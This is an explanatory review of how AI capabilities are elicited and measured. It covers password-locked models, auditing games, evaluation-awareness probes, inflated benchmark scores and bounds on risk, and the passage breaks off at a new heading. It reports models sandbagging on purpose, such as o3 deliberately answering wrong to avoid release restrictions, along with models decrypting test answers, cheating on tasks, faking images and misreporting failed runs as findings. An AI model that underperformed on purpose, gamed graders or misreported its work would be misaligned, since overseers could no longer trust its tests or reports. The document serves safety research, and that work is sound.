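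One example can be enough if it shows the model which of several tasks to do. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". The example shows which kind of reply is correct without teaching any arithmetic. Learning an answer format can also produce a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many of a model's weights could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original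 model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred weights can hardly store a new skill, so most of the skill was probably already in the model.

If a model shows an ability after a little training, that is therefore good evidence that it already had the ability. Needing a lot of training is much weaker evidence that the ability was absent, because the locked models knew the answers to MMLU questions and still needed hundreds of examples.

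### Transfer and control models

If training on one kind of task raises the score on a very different kind, the examples probably did not teach the second skill. Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock one model's programming and mathematics skills, and found that training on demonstrations of either could unlock the other. Transfer between subjects was often strong even when each subject had its own password.

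Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found the same with a model locked on many tasks. One demonstration of a graduate-level science question raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points and on noughts and crosses by 41. But a model locked only on hacking puzzles gained nothing on them from demonstrations of other tasks. A lack of transfer therefore does not show that the ability was missing, because the lock may have been narrow.

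Noughts and crosses is also a clear case of teaching. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in a demonstration. After one demonstration, most models scored nearly 100%. When Taylor and colleagues gave the broadly locked model this demonstration, it made no significant gains on the other tests.

Another check is to give the same training to a control model known to lack the ability, or at least not to be hiding it. If the control gains as much, the training may have taught the skill. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained small models to stop writing stories with a plot twist. When retrained, those models recovered the ability from fewer examples than a control model needed to learn it, and ended up better at it, so the first round of training had hidden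 the ability more than erased it.

Good controls are hard to find for large models. A single demonstration unlocked both of Taylor and colleagues' locked models, but it also raised one unlocked model's score on science questions by 10 points and another's score on reasoning tasks by 10 points. Nobody knows whether those gains came from new learning or from ability that ordinary prompts had missed, so subtracting a control's gain from the tested model's gain is only a rough correction.

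Training can also take a model past the ability that its makers hid. A model locked to hide its skill at hacking puzzles scored 13 points higher with the password, and about 35 points higher after training on one demonstration. The extra gain of roughly 22 points may come from better elicitation, from new learning, or partly from how the researchers chose the result. They trained for many passes and reported the one that scored best on the test itself, which tends to inflate the score.

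### Whether artificial locks resemble natural failures

A password-locked model follows a simple rule that researchers added at the end of its training. Models can also hold back without being trained to, and the cause may then be more complicated. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning tends to change a model's inner workings only slightly. A lock added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than a habit that developed over the whole of training.

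Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection by building locks into very small models from the start of training. The models had 18 million parameters and applied chains of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had been locked afterwards, but still only a small amount. This suggests that adding the lock late does not fully explain why unlocking was easy, but a toy task is weak evidence about a large model.

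The locks may make elicitation look too easy in two other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their strong models specifically on the task before hiding the ability, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than they would be from an ordinary model. The weak answers were also imitations of strong ones, and a few happened to be correct, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward. A model that actively resists may produce fewer of these. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the actions that reinforcement learning would have rewarded. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered their abilities.

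Greenblatt and colleagues think their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. The experiment with 10 to 100 weights is closer to the ordinary case because it did not use artificial locks. But without a password, nobody could check how much of the ability the models had before training.

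## Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers build password-locked models to stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately fail tests they could pass. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, so a model that sandbagged could reach the public with weaker safeguards than it needs.

### What counts as sandbagging

A sandbagging model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one because of the test or what a high score would lead to. Other failures look different. A model that doesn't know the answer will do no better when the stakes change. A refusal is usually visible in the reply. A model that gives the mediocre answer a typical person would write does so whether or not anyone is testing it.

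Deliberate underperformance is not clearly separate from refusal. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to stop refusing openly may leave it underperforming quietly instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests. Deliberate underperformance may be a learned habit, so the model need not reason its way to a wrong answer each time.

### Models told to underperform

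Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of sandbagging in language models. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of research into AI scheming, their prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it answered correctly under other instructions. Van der Weij and colleagues also found that prompting or fine-tuning could make leading models hide dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless tasks.

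*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when told to underperform. The second score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

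Psychologists have long detected faked memory loss by looking for scores well below chance, which suggest that a person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to fail, and found no significant below-chance score in any of 12 combinations. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks option C will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across four options, the same as if it were guessing. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging, although a score well below chance is good evidence of it.

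The evidence that models can sandbag when told to is strong. It says little about whether they would do so otherwise.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could spot sandbagging trained into a model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team could compare these models with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew to be honest.

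Two of the five models were sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tests by imitating the small model, and Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them features that might look suspicious. The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to fine-tune the models.

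| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles, overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of the small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

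After 160 person-hours without fine-tuning, the blue team had classified only Oak correctly. It said it would deploy only Cedar. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

Most of the false alarms came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. An AI agent that the blue team used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspicious because a score so close to half might be deliberate. The blue team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, since they expected more from a model of its apparent size, but Yew was just a weak model. They also tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a suspicious jump in scores. Several honest models improved as much as the sandbaggers, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

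The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained to recognise dishonesty gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had put into both Baobab and Oak for that reason. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration then revealed Cedar's sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, where it would have worked, or on Yew at all. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. More time would have corrected some of the mistakes, but not all. The same training also improved Baobab, which was not sandbagging, so fine-tuning was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for identifying which models were doing it.

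In an easier trial game, with honest models that had no odd habits, the blue team raised no false alarms and caught one of two sandbaggers. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often such an investigation would succeed. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

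### Models that underperform unasked

The evidence for unprompted sandbagging is much thinner and comes from staged situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research and told it that developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers had not told it to fail, but they had given it a goal and a reason why failing would serve that goal.

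A later version of this test leaves out the goal. The model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the loss of the tested ability and a block on its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report results for OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. The misbehaviour that the test looks for appeared in 1.7% of samples from a late training version and 10.8% of samples from the released version, which had been through further training, including safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the threatened consequences were at least part of the cause, because the behaviour persisted when researchers varied the set-up in many ways. Quartz describes a model that reasoned through its options and then deliberately answered six of ten questions wrong to seem less capable.

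This is evidence that a model can sandbag without an instruction or a stated goal. But o3 is a 2025 model, it did not misbehave in about nine samples out of ten, and the test explicitly stated the negative consequences of a high score. Ordinary capability tests contain no such warning. A model might still infer that high scores can lead to restrictions, since developers publish the policies that link the two.

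### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure this awareness, because the question itself suggests a test. Researchers instead look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, or train probes on its activations.

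Nguyen and colleagues' probe shows how the second method works. They gave Llama 3.3 70B pairs of prompts that were identical except for the answer to a question such as whether it was undergoing an evaluation. As in activation steering, they took the difference between the average activations for the two answers, at one layer, as a direction, v. For a new prompt with T tokens, whose activations at that layer are a₁ to a_T, the probe's score is

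score = (a₁·v + a₂·v + … + a_T·v) / T

Each product measures how far a token's activations point along v, and a cut-off on the average product separates "test" from "real use". Given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 52% for a random direction and 58% for a rule based on prompt length. It classed all the prompts in one existing set of deception tests as tests, and 94.2% in another, but only 37% in a third, whose short entries resembled real situations. It also sometimes classed real users' maths questions as tests because they looked like benchmark problems.

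A probe can show that a model represents the difference between tests and real use without showing that the model acts on it. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on WMDP and then pushed its activations along the probe's direction, they recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Amplifying a feature of the model's activity for Japanese emoticons recovered about a fifth of the loss, more than amplifying one for giving the best possible performance. Some of these gains may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from changing whether it treats the situation as a test.

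Written reasoning is easier to interpret, and by this measure evaluation awareness has risen. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of o3 samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, although broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

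OpenAI described its approach to the problem in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for misbehaviour. It also simulates deployment, which *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes as starting from real conversations, with identifying details removed, so that a new model faces something close to ordinary use.

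A model that writes less about being tested isn't necessarily less aware of it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might only show it less. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on an online forum, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos behaved as if it knew it was being tested, but its reasoning showed no sign of this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

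### Why recognising a test need not lower the score

A model that recognises it is being tested may perform better, worse or the same, depending on what behaviour it infers the test rewards.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six succeeded less often in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially when the description was right, and lowered it when the description was wrong. Much of the gap may therefore come from models guessing wrongly what the tester wants. These tests measure safe behaviour rather than skill, but the same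 mistake could lower a capability score even when a model is not trying to hide an ability.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also inflate its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model more honest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If cheating earned points, the line would lower Fable 5.2's score but make the score a better measure of skill. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and comes from a couple of days' work on one task.

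### The case for ordinary causes

Sceptics can explain most known elicitation gaps without assuming that models were sandbagging, since better memory in the harness, repairs to faulty tests and larger token budgets have all produced large gains. *Lessons from a Chimp* adds that in some of the best-known demonstrations of sandbagging, researchers had instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the behaviour was closer to obedience than to scheming.

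The sceptics are probably right about most gaps today. Their case is weaker for alignment tests, where models are often aware that they are being tested, and for any model whose reasoning no longer shows what drives its behaviour. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. This is a reason to doubt the test, but it is not evidence that the model hid any ability.

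The most direct evidence of sandbagging would be a score that changes with the consequences. A tester can give a model the same questions twice, once with a warning that a high score will block its release and once with a warning that a low score will. A model that lacks the ability should do equally badly both times. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran both versions on o3 and found that it mentioned being evaluated more often as training progressed, but only when a high score would block release. *Propensities Please* (2026) proposes a related test that trains a model on invented documents to strengthen its belief in the consequence, then checks whether its score falls. But the prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so a lower score would not show that it sandbags without being told to.

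Ordinary explanations for a low score would be less plausible if a model regularly did a task for users but failed it in tests with the same tools and budget. They would also be less plausible if adding random noise to the model's weights improved its score. Noise normally makes a model worse, but Tice and colleagues found that it can raise a sandbagging model's score. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game and got ambiguous results and false alarms, so a tester would want more than one of these signs before accusing a model of sandbagging.

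## When test scores overstate ability

Test scores can overstate how well a model will do at real work. The model may have seen the questions during training, found a shortcut or fooled the grader. The score may also be based on the best of many tries, or the tasks may be much tidier than real ones.

### Leaked questions and shortcuts

Many test questions are on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. When a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, researchers call the test contaminated, because the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve half of any set of similar questions, and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will score 65% on the test (the memorised 30% plus half of the other 70%), but only 50% on new questions.

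Developers sometimes also train models on material that resembles a well-known test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student specifically to do well on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The training may teach real skills, but the model is likely to improve more on the test than on other tasks.

Testers can reduce contamination by writing new questions and keeping most of them private. They can also compare an old test with a newer equivalent, as Epoch AI did with Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that models have a lot of information about. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the game's hardest difficulty and 35% at that of its sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, so the two figures don't show how much prior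 knowledge helped. But Astra's success in the newer game suggests that its skill didn't come only from training data about the older one.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason on questions it has never seen. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that language models of the time relied on surface features instead of logic when tested on whether one sentence follows from another. A model could, for example, answer "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut works for many pairs, but "The nurse near the pilot slept" does not imply "The pilot slept". If a test contains few pairs like this, a model using the shortcut will appear to reason well.

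### Graders that accept bad work

A model can also get credit for work it has not done. The Remote Labor Index shows how far a grader can be misled, because human reviewers judge the same work, deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D modelling, video and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. When the index came out in October 2025, Scale AI reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026.

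The centre also tried AI graders, which it had calibrated on older models. They overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a grader could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The graders still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so they could help someone choose between models but not estimate how much work a model can do.

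### Ceilings and floors

A model's ceiling on a task is the best it can do, and its floor is what it does every time. Because pass@k credits the best of several tries, it estimates the ceiling. To estimate the floor, testers use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model makes N attempts at a question and c of them are correct,

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

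Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. Any four of the six attempts include a success, so pass@4 is 100%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this measure on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers, all from Google, gave each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. Their main measure of the floor is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times.

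| Model | One attempt | At least one of four attempts at a question | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
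| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The first five models have the highest floors by this measure. They got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeats and variants. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right, because one failure fails the whole family.

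Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since they solved nearly every family at least once. This standard is generous, because one success in 16 attempts at four different questions is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a different explanation. If its errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a floor of about 70%. Its floor is much higher because its errors are concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

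Success on one question also did not reliably predict success on a close variant. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family of four similar questions, it usually made them on only one question. In 8% of wrong answers, the model took a shortcut like those of older models, solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

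Mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A tool for enlarging parts of an image might have helped, so the floor also depends on how testers run the model.

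The floor is probably higher than 86% on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the bias is smaller than if they had tested only the models used for selection. But newer models often share older models' weaknesses, and 15 of the 18 failed one variant.

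The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people tried each original question once, without a calculator, and averaged 90.8% on the questions the researchers kept. That is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 attempts right. If their errors were random, they would do so about 21% of the time, although human errors probably cluster too.

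### Tidy tasks and real work

Test designers usually give the model clear instructions, everything it needs, and a task whose answer is easy to check. An office worker may first have to search many messages for the relevant facts and work out what the client wants. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. A model can therefore earn a good deal of partial credit without finishing a job.

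In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt per task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

As Hong, Burnham and Bye point out, a score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' capabilities. Someone who knew the subject would have had to spot the mistake and rerun the experiment, so the work Astra had done well might have saved little time.

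Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and that none met its standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to be wary of AI graders.

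GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An overall score can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, of the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering. The index may summarise its benchmarks fairly and still be a poor guide to a job that needs a different mix of skills.

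The November result is strong evidence that benchmark scores can overstate how ready a model is to work alone, but weaker evidence about how much office work AI can do. It comes from one organisation, and the October round had so few tasks that one or two unlucky attempts could noticeably change a model's average. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove tasks once models can do them, models will fail most of the remaining tasks, however much other work they can already do.

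### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Contamination reduces it because a mathematics test then partly measures memory. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks: whether tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity), and whether tests of different abilities give different results (discriminant validity). If a test of honesty ranks models in almost the same order as a test of algebra, it may be measuring general skill more than honesty.

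Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, looks for such problems question by question. It extends item response theory, which ordinarily assumes a single ability. The multidimensional version allows several, and with two of them the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability matters for the question, and b sets the difficulty. Suppose a question is meant to test safety, but reasoning matters four times as much, with a₁ = 2 for reasoning, a₂ = 0.5 for safety and b = 0. A model with strong reasoning and weak safety (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1) passes 82% of the time. One with the opposite profile passes 18% of the time, so the less safe model gets the higher safety score.

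Ai2 fitted its method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six test reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, but the method did not use these labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

Most benchmarks mainly measured what their designers intended, but some did not. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Researchers usually class it as a safety test, but its scores tracked reasoning much more closely than they tracked safety. One question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber tests for age bias, but it also requires the model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may come from poor reading.

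Ai2's version of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, gives credit when a model refuses or fails to provide dangerous information, and models with stronger reasoning scored lower. A weak model can therefore look safe because it doesn't know the answers, and its score overstates how well it would behave if it did.

BenchMIRT's evidence for these two dimensions has limits. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* objects that analyses of this kind find the dimensions first and interpret them afterwards, so they never test a stated hypothesis against the data. Getting the same dimensions every time shows that the calculation is stable, but not that Ai2's names for them are right. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. It is unsurprising that a set of safety and reasoning tests produces safety and reasoning dimensions, and the method cannot find a skill that none of the 16 benchmarks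 requires, such as managing a long and messy project.

### Why the two errors do not cancel

Tests can underestimate a model's best performance and overestimate its reliability at the same time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly doubled its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with a better harness, so its score with the minimal harness far understated what it could do. On Humanity's First Exam, it got 94.1% right on a single try, but its floor was 76.6%, so the single-try score overstates its reliability for anyone who needs the same result every time.

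The same score can both understate and overstate what a model can do. Suppose a model always solves 30 tasks out of 100, solves each of another 60 half the time and never solves the last 10. Its average score on a single attempt is 60%. An attacker who can try each task ten times and recognise a success will solve about 90 of them. A firm that needs four correct results in a row will get them on about 34.

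The published 60% is 30 points too low for the attacker and 26 points too high for the firm. These errors nearly cancel on average, but each party needs a different figure. A regulator who considers the model less dangerous because it is unreliable will underestimate the attacker, who can discard the failures. A firm that learns the model can solve 90 of the tasks still can't leave it to work unsupervised.

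Improving one figure may also barely change the other. On Humanity's First Exam, increasing Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort raised its floor from 35.3% to 67.6%, while the chance that it solved at least one question in a family stayed above 99%. Better reliability would make the model much more useful to the firm but would hardly help an attacker who could already retry failed attempts.

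## What a low score can rule out

A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it cannot do, but a test only shows what it failed to do. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts to break into a simulated network and fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. At 95% confidence, the highest p that the result leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

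p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

After n failures and no successes, 3/n is a good approximation, which here gives 5%.

An attacker with a 4.9% success rate who made 100 attempts would still have a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A run of "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $250,000.

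The number of different tasks matters too. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten at each of six tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. The repeats then add no information, so the tester has only six independent results, and the model might still solve up to 39% of similar tasks.

These limits apply only to the procedure tested. How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often the procedure reveals that ability in models that have it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If the procedure would reveal the ability in 80% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the tester's estimate from 50% to 17%. If it would reveal the ability in only 20% of them, the estimate falls only to 44%, and repeating the same procedure barely lowers it further.

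Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell how close elicitation has come to the best possible. They add that a model which narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on the task. But they make a partial exception for misuse, where only the abilities people can elicit matter.

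### Bounding what people can draw out

In the Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Joshua Clymer explains when a test could give an upper bound on risk. The tester first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. The tester then builds similar tasks, elicits the model's best performance on them, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on that measure in real use. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

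The limit has to account for the danger that people might bring out a dangerous ability with a better harness or further training, and the danger that something in real use might unlock behaviour that never appeared in the test. In both cases, the tester needs a stand-in at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces.

For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, a group that tries to misuse the model. The argument works only if the red team is at least as good at misusing the model as the attackers are. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the terrorists, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research as it comes out.

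The comparison is much less favourable when the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can have advantages over outsiders, such as access to fine-tuning and to versions of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, which experts think a determined state could do. They also disappear if the developer publishes the weights, since no red team can stand in for everyone who might work on the model over the following years. Clymer therefore limits the argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

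### Bounding what real use might unlock

Even with a strong red team, the model itself may perform worse in tests than in real use. One response is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. A low score from this version counts as an upper limit on the model's capabilities only if the developer has listed every plausible way the model might underperform, training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely.

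The list could miss something. Clymer's own includes sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating people. Training can remove a behaviour only if it shows up during training. Reluctance to do harm probably does, so mixing a few dangerous tasks into the training should remove it. A sandbagging model might underperform only on the few tests that matter most to its goals, and then training would not remove the sandbagging.

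The developer therefore needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. When Clymer wrote the essay, models seemed barely able to think of sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 has since sandbagged in staged tests, so developers can no longer assume that leading models can't do it.

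The other two checks work better for familiar skills. A model that sandbags on a few programming tasks will have an odd dip in its results. If it sandbags on all programming, it will have to do so while engineers are working to improve its programming. But nobody knows how well a model should do at a task like fooling a probe that reads its activations, so a low score there would raise no suspicion.

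A developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it on held-out examples. This argument depends on three further premises.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks | There are few tasks, and the model holds back on only one of them; or the model recognises that it didn't write the demonstrations |
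| Underperforming earns a worse result in training | People cannot demonstrate or recognise the best answer |
| Training removes behaviour that earns a worse result | There are too few demonstrations; the behaviour is too rare to affect training much; or the model avoids trying the strategies that training would reward |

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model fails one of the test tasks, which is to cooperate secretly with another AI system. It may be holding back on that task alone, and training on the first five would not have exposed this.

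Human demonstrations can also teach a poor strategy. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people cannot demonstrate a kind of attack they have not discovered, although reinforcement learning could still reward one.

The best evidence that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities comes from trying it on models known to have them, such as password-locked models. These trials estimate how often a procedure finds an ability that the model has. Clymer thinks a few varied trials would be very informative, but they cannot test whether a procedure would find an ability that nobody has yet managed to bring out, because there would be no known score to compare with.

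### Sorting failures into fixable and real

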